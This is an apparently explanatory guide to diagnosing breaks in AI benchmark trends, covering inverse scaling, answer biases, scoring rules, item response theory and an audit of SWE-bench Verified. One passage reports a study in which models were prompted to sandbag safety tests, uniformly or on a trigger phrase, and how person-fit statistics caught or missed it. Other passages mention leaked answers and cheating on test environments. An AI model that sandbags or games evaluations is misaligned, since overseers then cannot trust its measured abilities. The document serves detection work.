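One winner, NeQA, consists of existing multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted after "is". One item asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored about 50%, and many larger ones scored below that. The larger models apparently linked beagles with dogs and missed the negation.

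In Hindsight Neglect, another winner, the task is to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value (the average result if someone made the bet many times). In the prompt's worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In each test item, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that answers based on the outcome therefore matches all the examples but gets every test item wrong.

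Suppose a model uses a shortcut on a share s of two-option items and guesses on the rest, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on a share m of the items. If the model is equally likely to use it on any item, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + s(1 − 2m)/2

| Share of items on which the model uses the shortcut | Shortcut always right (m = 0) | Right half the time (m = 0.5) | Always wrong (m = 1) |
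|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

A growing tendency to link beagles with dogs can raise the score, leave it flat or lower it, depending on which items the test contains. This link gives the right answer on the original questions, without "not". Running both versions on the same models would show whether accuracy rises on the original questions while it falls on the negated ones. The failure on negated questions would still matter to anyone who asks them, but it would not mean that larger models contain less information about beagles.

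In a third winning task, Modus Tollens, models judge whether a logical conclusion is valid. It has the same flaw as the all-primes test, because the right answer is "Yes" on all 1,236 items. In most model families, the smaller models scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards one answer probably explains such extreme scores. Adding invalid arguments, for which the answer is "No", would show whether the larger models were worse at logic or only more inclined to answer "No".

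A score well below 50% is a useful clue in cases like these, because a model that was only guessing would score near 50%. On the 300 items of NeQA, the standard error of a score from guessing is 2.9 points, so a model that scores 40%, more than three standard errors below 50%, is probably doing something systematic.

### Larger models and the distractor explanation

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved on the remaining one.

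They suggest, as Wu and Lo later did, that medium-sized models perform an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, and large models ignore the distractor and do the true task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They add that measuring the distractor task separately would be an imperfect test, because skill at it might also help with the true task.

The upturns were often modest. On several tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, and the best accuracy on negated questions was close to chance. Wei and colleagues tested only four model sizes, so the evidence for some of the upturns comes from a single model.

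The prompt also changed the trends. On the four tasks where accuracy had kept falling as models grew, adding one solved example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written reasoning, accuracy on negated questions rose steadily with model size. An analyst who sees a reversal on such a test should therefore vary the prompt as well as the items.

### Answer tendencies in 1,348 models

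Right-or-wrong records can show that a model has a default answer even if nobody kept its responses. Web of Lies, part of BIG-Bench Hard, has 250 yes-or-no questions. Luo and colleagues found that a model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, for a score of 48.8%, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse and scored 51.2%. Replacing BgGPT with Hebrew-Gemma would raise the score by 2.4 points but change the result on every item.

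To look for such tendencies across 1,348 models and 5,761 items, they used a latent space item response model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ + β − d

Here θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the item is, and d is the distance between the model and the item on a fitted two-dimensional map. For a given θ and β, a model is more likely to answer an item correctly if the item is closer to it. Items that the same models do unexpectedly well or badly on are placed close together.

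Items from the same task often clustered by correct answer. Luo and colleagues scored this clustering from 0 (chance level) to 1 (all of an item's ten nearest neighbours share its answer). The score was 0.96 for yes-or-no items and 0.37 for items with lettered options. They added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse when a particular answer was correct. This reduced the yes-or-no score to 0.37, or to 0.11 when the tendency could differ between tasks.

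Comparing rankings with and without each model's average answer effect shows how these tendencies affected scores. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. Leaving out the answer effect moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median move across all models was 61 places, or 22 when the effect was allowed to differ between tasks.

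These moves depend heavily on the convention of weighting all answer categories equally. Only the differences between a model's answer effects are meaningful, so the study sets their average over 41 categories to zero. Seventeen of those categories are numbers from a single counting task, which therefore gets 41% of the weight though it has only 4% of the items. If categories were weighted by their number of items, the average effect would be zero for every model, and removing that average would change no ranks. The new ranks therefore show the effect of counting rare answers as much as common ones, rather than the effect of removing a bias.

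Luo and colleagues' own checks also suggest caution. In a separate experiment, they scored models either on the letter of the chosen option or on its text. Correcting the letter-based ranking for answer effects lowered its rank correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88 across 17 models. Answer effects can also mix a preference for a letter with preferences for a position or an option's content. When the researchers reassigned the letters, 18 models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time, so letter preference was not the main influence on those choices.

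An analyst can usually explain a break between two models without a map, by grouping the items by correct answer and comparing the models' accuracy on each group. If the responses are available, the analyst can also count how often each model gave each answer.

### Strict and loose scoring

The 3.9-point fall on IFBench from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks to 0.04 points under loose scoring, which applies the same checks as strict scoring after standardising some surface formatting. Xu and Wu sorted the 15,000 responses from each model as follows:

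| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under the strict rule | 9,418 | 9,696 | 9,111 |
| Formatting failure | 945 | 771 | 1,352 |
| Wrong | 4,635 | 4,528 | 4,534 |
| Refusal | 2 | 5 | 3 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, correct responses fell by 585, formatting failures rose by 581 and wrong answers rose by only 6. The formatting failures appear to be the responses that pass only the loose rule, so these counts are not independent confirmation. Formatting also explains much of the earlier gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, when correct responses rose by 278 and formatting failures fell by 174. Over both upgrades, the score fell by 2.0 points under the strict rule and rose by about 0.7 under the loose one.

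Whether the 3.9-point fall is an artifact depends on what the test is for. A program that needs output in an exact format will fail more often with the new model, as Xu and Wu point out, but a person reading the same output may not notice the difference. The analyst should also repeat the item-by-item comparison under the loose rule.

The same breakdown can also rule out formatting as the cause of a fall. On Omni-MATH hard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5, but formatting failures fell from 26 to 0 and wrong answers rose from 2,326 to 2,555 out of 5,000.

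A change of scoring rule can reverse the direction of a trend. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and submitted the unedited responses to an automatic judge. The pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%, so the model had become better at the problems but worse at following the instruction.

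Formatting can cause a score to rise as well as fall. In the same study, GPT-4 answered questions through an agent, a program that let it search Wikipedia. Its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between March and June. At least some of the March failures were correct answers that the program could not read because they were not in the required format.

### Topics that moved in opposite directions

Cacioli split the changes between model versions by topic, using 500 items each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1's reliable gains outnumbered its losses in every topic except physics, where it had 0.66 gains for each loss. Qwen 3 had more gains than losses in every topic except law, where the ratio was 0.80. Someone who chose either model for its higher overall score could have got a worse one for their own field.

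The evidence for these reversals is weak. It comes from two pairs of small models, and the ratios leave out the 52% of items for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair that both models always passed or always failed. The index used to classify the remaining items also labels too many noisy changes as reliable. In a chi-squared test, the mix of gains, losses and unchanged items differed between topics for both pairs, but this does not show that performance on physics or law in particular got worse.

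A rough calculation shows how easily chance could produce these reversals. If physics accounted for a quarter of the 591 changed items in the Llama pair, a ratio of 0.66 would mean about 59 gains and 89 losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur just under 2% of the time. If law accounted for a quarter of the 560 changed items in the Qwen pair, there would be about 62 gains and 78 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

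Cacioli argues that regression to the mean cannot explain the pattern, because it would affect the same topics in both model families. It would do so only if both old models had the same strengths. If Llama 3 was unusually good at physics for a model of its size and Qwen 2.5 was unusually good at law, regression could produce these reversals.

Topic results are even less stable when the groups are small. Xu and Wu's 500 SuperGPQA items cover 13 disciplines, and the score rose by 2.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5:

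| Discipline | Items | Change (points) | Contribution to the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 180 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Engineering | 135 | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| Medicine | 57 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| History | 16 | +19.1 | +0.6 |
| Law | 6 | +24.0 | +0.3 |
| Military science | 4 | −27.5 | −0.2 |
| Seven others | 102 | +3.8 | +0.8 |

The largest swings were in law and military science, but engineering contributed the most to the total. At the next upgrade, military science rose by 16.0 points and law fell by 6.0.

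With 50 attempts per item, the fall in military science is more than five standard errors, so the two models almost certainly differ on those four questions. But four questions are weak evidence about military science as a subject, because changing from always right to always wrong on just one would lower the group's score by 25 points. To learn about the subject, the analyst would need more items, since more attempts at the same four would not help.

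### False findings from many subsets

Testing many subsets produces false findings, just as testing many items does. If nothing has changed in any of 20 subsets, testing each at the 5% level yields one false finding on average (20 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. When subsets overlap, as "physics" and "hard physics" do, their false findings tend to occur together, which changes that chance but not the average.

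The number of subsets grows quickly. Thirteen disciplines, three difficulty levels and two scoring rules give 78 combinations, and testing them all would yield about four false findings on average. An analyst who looks at all 78 and tests only the most striking one has still in effect made 78 comparisons.

One safeguard is to choose the groups before looking at the changes. A benchmark's own discipline labels are suitable because its makers assigned them without knowing how the new model would do. Cacioli publicly registered the study's plan before collecting any data, and Xu and Wu fixed their lists of items in advance. The analyst should also report every split, including those that showed nothing, so readers can judge how likely the best result was to arise by chance.

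A stricter threshold also helps. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a 5% level becomes 0.25% for 20 subsets. In the rough calculation for Llama and physics, multiplying the p-value by four, the number of topics, raises it to about 7%, so the result is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and works for both groups and single items.

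When the subsets overlap or the search was informal, the analyst can use a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the topic labels among the items, repeats the whole search and records the largest difference, measured in standard errors so that tiny groups do not dominate. After 1,000 shuffles, the real difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds at least 950 of the recorded ones. This works only if the analyst can write the search down as a fixed procedure.

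The best safeguard is to test the explanation on new items. An analyst can search half of the benchmark for a pattern and check it on the other half, or write new items on which the explanation clearly predicts the result. If GPT-4 had merely switched its default answer, the June version should have done well on composites where the March version failed. Narayanan and Kapoor tested that prediction directly on 500 composites, and the result was far too large to be due to chance.

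## Measuring how concentrated the break is

A jump of eight points on a 200-item benchmark can come from 16 items or from 80. Splitting the items by difficulty, topic or answer shows which kinds of item changed. The analyst also needs to know how many items account for the break, and whether that number is unusually small. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) suggests item response theory for this, because it helps separate broad gains in capability from progress on a narrow subset of items.

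### Observed minus predicted pass rates

An item's excess is its observed pass rate minus the pass rate the earlier trend predicted. If the trend predicted 0.62 and the new model's pass rate is 0.90, the excess is 0.28. The average excess over all items is the aggregate score minus the trend's prediction for it.

The item response formula avoids the impossible predictions above 1 that can come from extending each item's own trend. The analyst estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the models released before the break, extends the trend in ability to the new model's release date, and puts that ability into the formula for each item. If the average prediction differs from the score that the aggregate trend predicted, the analyst adjusts the ability until they match. The fit must exclude the new model, because its surprising results would shift the item estimates and shrink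 the excesses.

Errors in the item estimates, a known risk when there are few models, produce false excesses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows how large these errors can be for discrimination. It split its models into two halves, fitted each half separately and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

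Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a true discrimination of 2, but the fitted discrimination is 6. For a model with an ability of 1, the predicted pass rate is 0.95 and the true one is 0.73, so the item will show a loss of 0.22 that never happened. As a check, the analyst can predict the last model before the break from the models before it. If many items already show large excesses for that model, the predictions are too rough to use in explaining the break.

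### Counting the items

The analyst should add up the positive excesses (gains) and the negative ones (losses) separately, so that they don't cancel. If gᵢ is the gain on item i, the effective number of gaining items is

effective number = (Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ²

When n items gain equally and the rest gain nothing, the effective number is n. If those n gains are unequal, the effective number is less than n, because squaring gives large gains more weight. Economists use the same formula to convert a market's concentration into an equivalent number of equal-sized firms. The analyst can calculate the effective number of losing items in the same way.

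A second measure, the reset test, counts the fewest items that would have to return to their predicted pass rates for the break to disappear. The analyst resets the item with the largest gain to its predicted pass rate, then the next largest, and stops when the score is inside the trend's prediction interval. This is the range in which the new score should fall, usually with 95% probability, if the trend continues. For a score below the trend, the analyst resets the largest losses first instead. Because each item contributes separately to the average score, this order always gives the smallest possible number.

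Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, the new model scores 8 points above the trend, and the interval is ±4 points. Eight points on 200 items equal 16 items' worth of pass rate, and the reset has to remove 8 of them. Here are four ways to produce this break:

| Pattern | Total gains | Total losses | Effective number of gaining items | Items to reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 items gain 1.0 each | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
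| 80 items gain 0.2 each | 16 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 8 items gain 1.0 and 40 gain 0.2 | 16 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| 40 items gain 0.8 and 20 lose 0.8 | 32 | 16 | 40 | 10 |

In the third pattern, the reset test gives the same result as in the first, although half of the gain is spread over 40 items. In the fourth, resetting ten items is enough even though 60 changed, because the losses cancelled half of the gains.

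If the analyst dropped items instead of resetting them and kept the same interval, the first pattern would need 9 items and the second 50, because the remaining gains would be averaged over a shorter test. Dropping items also changes the earlier models' scores, so the analyst would have to recalculate the trend.

Published results rarely allow the full calculation, but Xu and Wu's difficulty groups for Omni-MATH hard allow a rough version. Xu and Wu report that the average pass rate on the five problems rated hardest rose from 37.2% with GPT-5.4 to 60.4% with GPT-5.5, then fell to 39.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those five problems make up 5% of the test and contributed 1.1 of the 4.1 points that the overall score lost from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The fall was therefore uneven, but most of it, 3.0 points, came from the other problems.

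### What economists learned from dropping data

The reset test resembles a method that Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a study's conclusion, such as the sign of an effect. Trying every subset is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to remove four data points from 400, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

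The method estimates how much the result would change if each data point counted slightly less. It then adds up these influences, starting with the largest, until the total reaches the change being tested for. Rerunning the analysis once without the selected points gives the actual change, and the largest change that removing that many points could cause is at least that big. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity, notes that the estimate is most accurate when the subset is small. Errors for larger subsets matter less, because a conclusion that changes only after many data points are removed is not fragile.

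An analyst doesn't need the approximation for an average score. It would help with METR's time horizon, because that comes from a fitted curve, where removing one task changes the influence of the others.

In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the average effect on household profit. In a study of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme, in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of some health effects. Other results held after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. Broderick and colleagues found that this fragility arises when the effect is small relative to the noise in the data, even if the sample is so large that the standard error is tiny. It can occur without outliers or a wrong statistical model.

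The reset test has the same weakness. If all 200 items gain exactly 0.041, the score is 4.1 points above the trend, just outside the interval of ±4. Resetting five items brings it back inside, even though the gain is spread perfectly evenly and the effective number is 200. A small reset number is therefore evidence of concentration only if the score is well outside the interval.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies the idea to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

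The ranking method uses only which models met and which one won, so removing different votes could have had the same effect. Reading those two prompts would therefore do little to explain why the ranking was fragile. It is more useful to know that the top two models were almost tied.

### Why the largest gains always look influential

The reset test starts with the largest gains, and some of those are large by chance. Suppose the trend predicts a pass rate of 0.50 on each of 200 items and the new model's true pass rate is 0.58 on every one. Without noise, the effective number is 200 and the analyst has to reset 100 items to bring the 8-point excess down to 4. With a limited number of attempts, the same uniform gain looks far more concentrated:

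| Attempts per item | Effective number of gaining items (approx.) | Items to reset (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 16 |
| 10 | 93 | 24 |
| 50 | 130 | 47 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 100 |

The effective number is higher with one attempt than with ten because every apparent gain is then the same size, 0.5.

With ten attempts, the 24 items the test selects have an average measured excess of about 0.33. If the evaluator ran the new model on them again, the average would be about 0.08, the same as for any other items. Resetting them to their predicted values would then lower the score by about one point instead of four. As with difficulty ratings, the remedy is to choose the items on one set of attempts and measure their contribution on another.

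The analyst also needs to know what the measures would be if nothing but ability had changed. A simulation can provide this comparison:

1. Keep the difficulties and discriminations from the earlier models, and find the single ability at which the formula's average pass rate equals the new model's score.
2. Use the formula to calculate each item's pass rate at that ability, and simulate as many attempts per item as the evaluator made.
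3. Calculate the total gains, total losses, effective number and reset number from the simulated results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times and see where the real values fall in the simulated range.

In the example with ten attempts, the simulated reset numbers would cluster around 24, so a real value of 22 would be unremarkable. A real value well below the simulated range means the break was more concentrated than a common shift could explain.

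The simulation also accounts for the way a common shift helps some items more than others. In the earlier example, with five difficulty strata of 40 items each, a rise of 1 in ability gives an effective number of about 150 even without noise, so an equal gain on all 200 items is the wrong baseline for a real break.

However, the simulation assumes that models follow the formula exactly, and real models don't. Xu and Wu found reliable gains and losses in all nine of their comparisons, so a pure common shift is probably too strict a standard. The analyst should calculate the same measures for several earlier upgrades that stayed on trend. If their reset numbers were also well below the simulated range, a low number at the break is not unusual. These comparisons should use the same number of attempts per item, because noise strongly affects the measures.

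### Tests for item drift

The excess over the trend includes any common shift in ability. To isolate item drift, the analyst replaces the ability predicted by the trend with the ability that best fits the new model's results. In a Rasch model fitted this way by maximum likelihood, the excesses add up to zero, so a large gain on some items appears with small losses on the others.

Educational testers have long had to decide whether a question is unfair to one group of students or whether that group simply knows less of the subject. Their tests for differential item functioning compare students of equal ability. The Mantel–Haenszel test, named after two statisticians, uses the total score as a rough measure of ability and doesn't require an item response model. To use it on a benchmark, an analyst can compare models released before and after a certain date. The invented results below are for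 one item, with 20 models in each cell:

| Score on the rest of the benchmark | Older models right / wrong | Newer models right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 8 / 12 | 16 / 4 |
| 60–80% | 14 / 6 | 18 / 2 |

The test combines the score bands into one odds ratio. For each band k with nₖ models,

odds ratio = Σₖ (new right × old wrong / nₖ) ÷ Σₖ (new wrong × old right / nₖ)

In this example, the ratio is (16 × 12/40 + 18 × 6/40) ÷ (4 × 8/40 + 2 × 14/40), or 7.5 ÷ 1.5, which is 5. At the same overall score, the newer models' odds of getting this item right are five times the older models'. A value of 1 would mean no drift. The accompanying significance test gives a p-value below 1%, though an analyst who tests every item on a benchmark has to correct for the number of tests.

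If many items have drifted, the total score is a poor measure of ability, so testers often remove the flagged items from it and run the test again. In AI benchmarks, models from the same family are also not independent, which makes the p-values too small. If a new model beats every earlier one, no older model has the same score to compare it with. Smaller models from the same release may make the comparison possible, but otherwise the analyst has to rely on the item response formula.

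An analyst can use an item response model to estimate each item's difficulty separately before and after the break. To put the two sets of estimates on a common scale, the analyst chooses anchor items that they assume have not changed. They shift one scale until the anchors have the same average difficulty on both, then test the other items for any remaining difference in difficulty.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used this method to compare English benchmarks with their translations, on about 100 models. For each language, the anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. After correcting for multiple tests, the study found drift in an average of 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of school-level mathematics problems (range 34% to 63% across ten languages), and 31.8% in a translated version of MMLU (range 21% to 69%).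 For an item of medium difficulty, the average drift would change the pass rate by about 22 percentage points, and the average drift among flagged items would change it by about 38.

The study concludes that the instability comes from particular items rather than whole languages. But before the test, matching the anchors removes any effect that a language has equally on all items, so the results cannot show how large that effect is. The anchors were also chosen from the same data for being stable, which makes the other items look somewhat less stable by comparison.

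The choice of anchors can reverse the result. Suppose a change in scoring makes 80 of 100 items easier by the same amount and does not affect the other 20. The test flags the 80 items as easier if the anchors come from the 20, but flags the 20 as harder if the anchors come from the 80. Both results fit the data equally well, and only outside knowledge, such as a record of which items the new scoring rule affects, can show which is right.

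### One ability for each model

A dynamic item response model adds a trend in ability over time to the usual formula. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, built one for 1,983 students in a Mississippi school district who took computerised reading tests between 2007 and 2009. In their model, a student's ability on test day t is

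θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + c(1 − ρθₜ₋₁)Δ + w

Here c is the student's growth rate, ρ slows growth as ability rises, Δ is the number of days since the last test, capped at 14, and w is a random change. The cap allows for holidays, when a student's reading may not improve.

A series of model releases can take the place of a student. *Longitudinal evaluation of large language models* (anonymous, 2026), as described by Xu and Wu, takes this approach with 18 GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. It uses one response per item to estimate how ability changed from model to model, then calculates how much the chance of success changed for items of different difficulty and discrimination. This can show, for example, whether an upgrade mainly helped on hard items.

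A model with a single ability and only positive discriminations cannot represent an upgrade that helped on some items and hurt on others, because any change in ability moves every item's predicted chance of success in the same direction. If someone fitted such a model to the Omni-MATH hard results, the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would appear as an improvement on all 100 problems, including the six on which GPT-5.5 did reliably worse.

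Those losses would appear only in the differences between the fitted and actual results. According to Xu and Wu, the 18-model study includes the caveat that finding opposite movements requires looking at which answers changed, and that one response per item is not enough for this. An analyst with only one response per item could still average the differences over groups of items chosen in advance, which would reveal a loss on a whole topic but not on one item.

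A single ability is a reasonable summary only if little systematic variation remains after accounting for it, an assumption stated in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. On safety benchmarks, a good deal remains. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models score higher on some of these benchmarks by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the refusal tests, each correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

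An update that makes a model more cautious would therefore tend to raise its scores on one kind of request and lower them on the other. If a benchmark mixed both kinds, the analyst would need at least two abilities per model, or items with negative discrimination, to represent the update.

Even measuring several abilities misses many differences between models on individual items. The same study compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 pairs that a 40-item ability test could not separate on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs still had different results on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 items, though some of these differences are noise.

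### A disturbance that is equal on every item

Tests for item drift cannot detect a disturbance that makes every item easier or harder by the same amount on the ability scale. If ability rises by δ, the exponent in the item response formula contains

a((θ + δ) − b) = a(θ − (b − δ))

The left side describes a model that has become more capable by δ, while the right side describes an unchanged model on a test whose items have all become easier by δ. Both give the same pass rate on every item, so adding items or attempts can't distinguish them. Anchor items don't help, because the disturbance affects them too.

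A disturbance that affects every item can still be detected if it doesn't change scores the way a change in ability would. Suppose a new harness crashes on 10% of attempts, whatever the item. The success rate falls from 0.98 to 0.88 on an easy item and from 0.50 to 0.45 on one of medium difficulty. If both items have a discrimination of 1, ability would have to fall by about 1.9 to explain the first drop, but only by about 0.2 to explain the second. Testing for drift would reveal this mismatch.

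Timing can also help separate temporary effects from changes in ability. The reading-test model includes a term for how well a student did on a particular day, for reasons such as health or mood. Like ability, this daily effect changes the chance of success on all of that day's questions. The model can separate the two because a bad day passes, while a change in ability carries over to the next test. Wang, Berger and Burdick warn that some of their parameters would be hard to tell apart if the tests were equally spaced. An evaluator can find a temporary fault in the same way by repeating a benchmark on several days, but a permanent change to the harness would look like a lasting change in ability.

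*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how well response patterns expose a deliberate change in behavior. Models were told to be as cautious as possible because they were under evaluation. Some instructions applied to every item, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The test used 196 items from HarmBench, which counts a refusal as correct, so this form of sandbagging (misrepresenting ability on a test) made models look safer than they were.

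The detection method, called person fit, measures how improbable a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is for its estimated ability. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering an easy item correctly and a 5% chance of answering a hard one correctly. It has about a 90% chance of getting only the easy item right and a 0.25% chance of getting only the hard item right, though both patterns score one out of two. The person-fit statistic adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the model's answers to each item and compares the total with what the formula predicts.

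The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 10% of 171 ordinary models would trigger it. This is better than relying on the formula alone, because ordinary models don't follow it exactly either.

| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged by person fit | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest harm category or trigger phrase | 90% and 97% | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| Every item | 35% | +1.69 |

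The selective instructions barely changed the estimated ability but produced improbable response patterns. The instruction that applied to every item changed the estimated ability far more, but person fit mostly failed to detect it. With two of the three wordings, person fit flagged only 18% to 20% of these runs, not far above the false-alarm rate. It flagged 70% with the third wording, which gave the model an incentive, perhaps because that wording affected some items more than others. In their summary, the researchers write that a uniformly changed model "simply looked like a normal model with a different ability".

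The researchers could catch most of these runs only by comparing them with earlier results. A 40-item test flagged 84% of them because the model's estimated ability differed from its historical value. The two methods together detected 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. All the models were following a prompt, so the rates could be lower for a model trained to evade detection.

The comparison with earlier results adds little for a trend break, because it would flag a real improvement just as readily and the analyst already knows that the score has moved.

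## Inspecting the items that drive the break

A table of right and wrong answers can show that ten items account for most of a jump, but not whether the new model solved those items, remembered the answers or passed a faulty test. To find out, someone has to read the items and the transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did on each attempt.

### Choosing items and controls

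The analyst starts with the 40 items that rose furthest above the trend, or fell furthest below it if the score fell, and compares them with 40 control items that stayed close to it. If 30% of the whole benchmark is faulty, 40 items picked at random would include about 12 faulty ones, so finding 12 faulty items among the 40 that rose most would not suggest that faults caused the jump. If reviewers find faults in 24 of the items that rose and 12 of the controls, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

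The controls should resemble the items that drive the break in topic, format and difficulty. They cannot match those items on both observed and predicted pass rate, because the difference between the two is the excess that sets those items apart. Matching on the predicted rate is usually better, since a fault that rejects correct answers lowers the observed rate and makes an item look hard. The new model will then pass the controls far less often than the items whose pass rates rose, which could reveal to reviewers which items are controls. Showing reviewers one passing and one failing attempt per item, where both exist, reduces this problem.

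The review then goes as follows:

1. The analyst shuffles the two groups together and removes the scores, model names and release dates.
2. At least two reviewers check each item's question, answer key and tests before they see any model's work, because a confident wrong answer could sway them.
3. They read the transcripts, still without the scores, and judge whether the work is correct and how the model arrived at it.
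4. They choose a cause from a fixed list, and a third reviewer settles disagreements.
5. The analyst reveals the groups and compares how often each cause occurs in them.
6. The analyst corrects the faults, rescores every model in the trend and recalculates the break.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists four common faults in items: a wrong key, bad grading, ambiguity and a need for skills outside the ones the test is meant to measure. To explain a break, reviewers also need categories for what happened during the attempt:

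| Cause | What reviewers find | Usual effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | A careful solution disagrees with the key | Lowers it | Correct the key and rescore saved answers |
| Faulty test | The test rejects correct work or accepts wrong work | Either | Repair the test and rescore saved work |
| Ambiguity | More than one answer is defensible | Usually lowers it | Accept every defensible answer, or drop the item for all models |
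| Leaked answer | The model uses details that the task does not contain | Raises it | Write a new version of the item |
| Shortcut | The answer is right for a reason unrelated to the skill | Raises it | Write a version on which the shortcut fails |
| Cheating | The model exploits the test environment or breaks the rules | Raises it | Close the loophole and run the item again |
| Run failure | The attempt crashed or ran out of time | Lowers it | Run the item again |
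| Real solution | The work is correct and the model did it | None | None |

A faulty item does not necessarily contribute to the break. If the key is wrong and both models give the right answer, both score zero on the item. It contributes only if one model gives the keyed answer more often than the other, perhaps because it has seen the key. Reviewers therefore also have to check whether correcting each fault would change the difference between the models' scores.

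### An audit of failures

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real fixes to open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. After earlier large gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82:

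| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

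If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would largely explain a stall near 80%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

One transcript suggests how GPT-5.2 did it. The tests for a task from Django, a web framework, require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django introduced it. In the response matrix, the attempt would look like any other success on a hard task.

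To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 knew the solutions, so a judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. These conversations are good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they do not show how many points this added to any score, because a model that can recite a fix might have been able to write it anyway.

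The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. If a test accepted every submission, o3 would have passed it all 64 times and the task would not have been audited. The 82 faulty tasks, 16.4% of the benchmark, are therefore a minimum. The 59.4% fault rate among the audited tasks doesn't apply to the other 362, which could have fewer faults or different ones.

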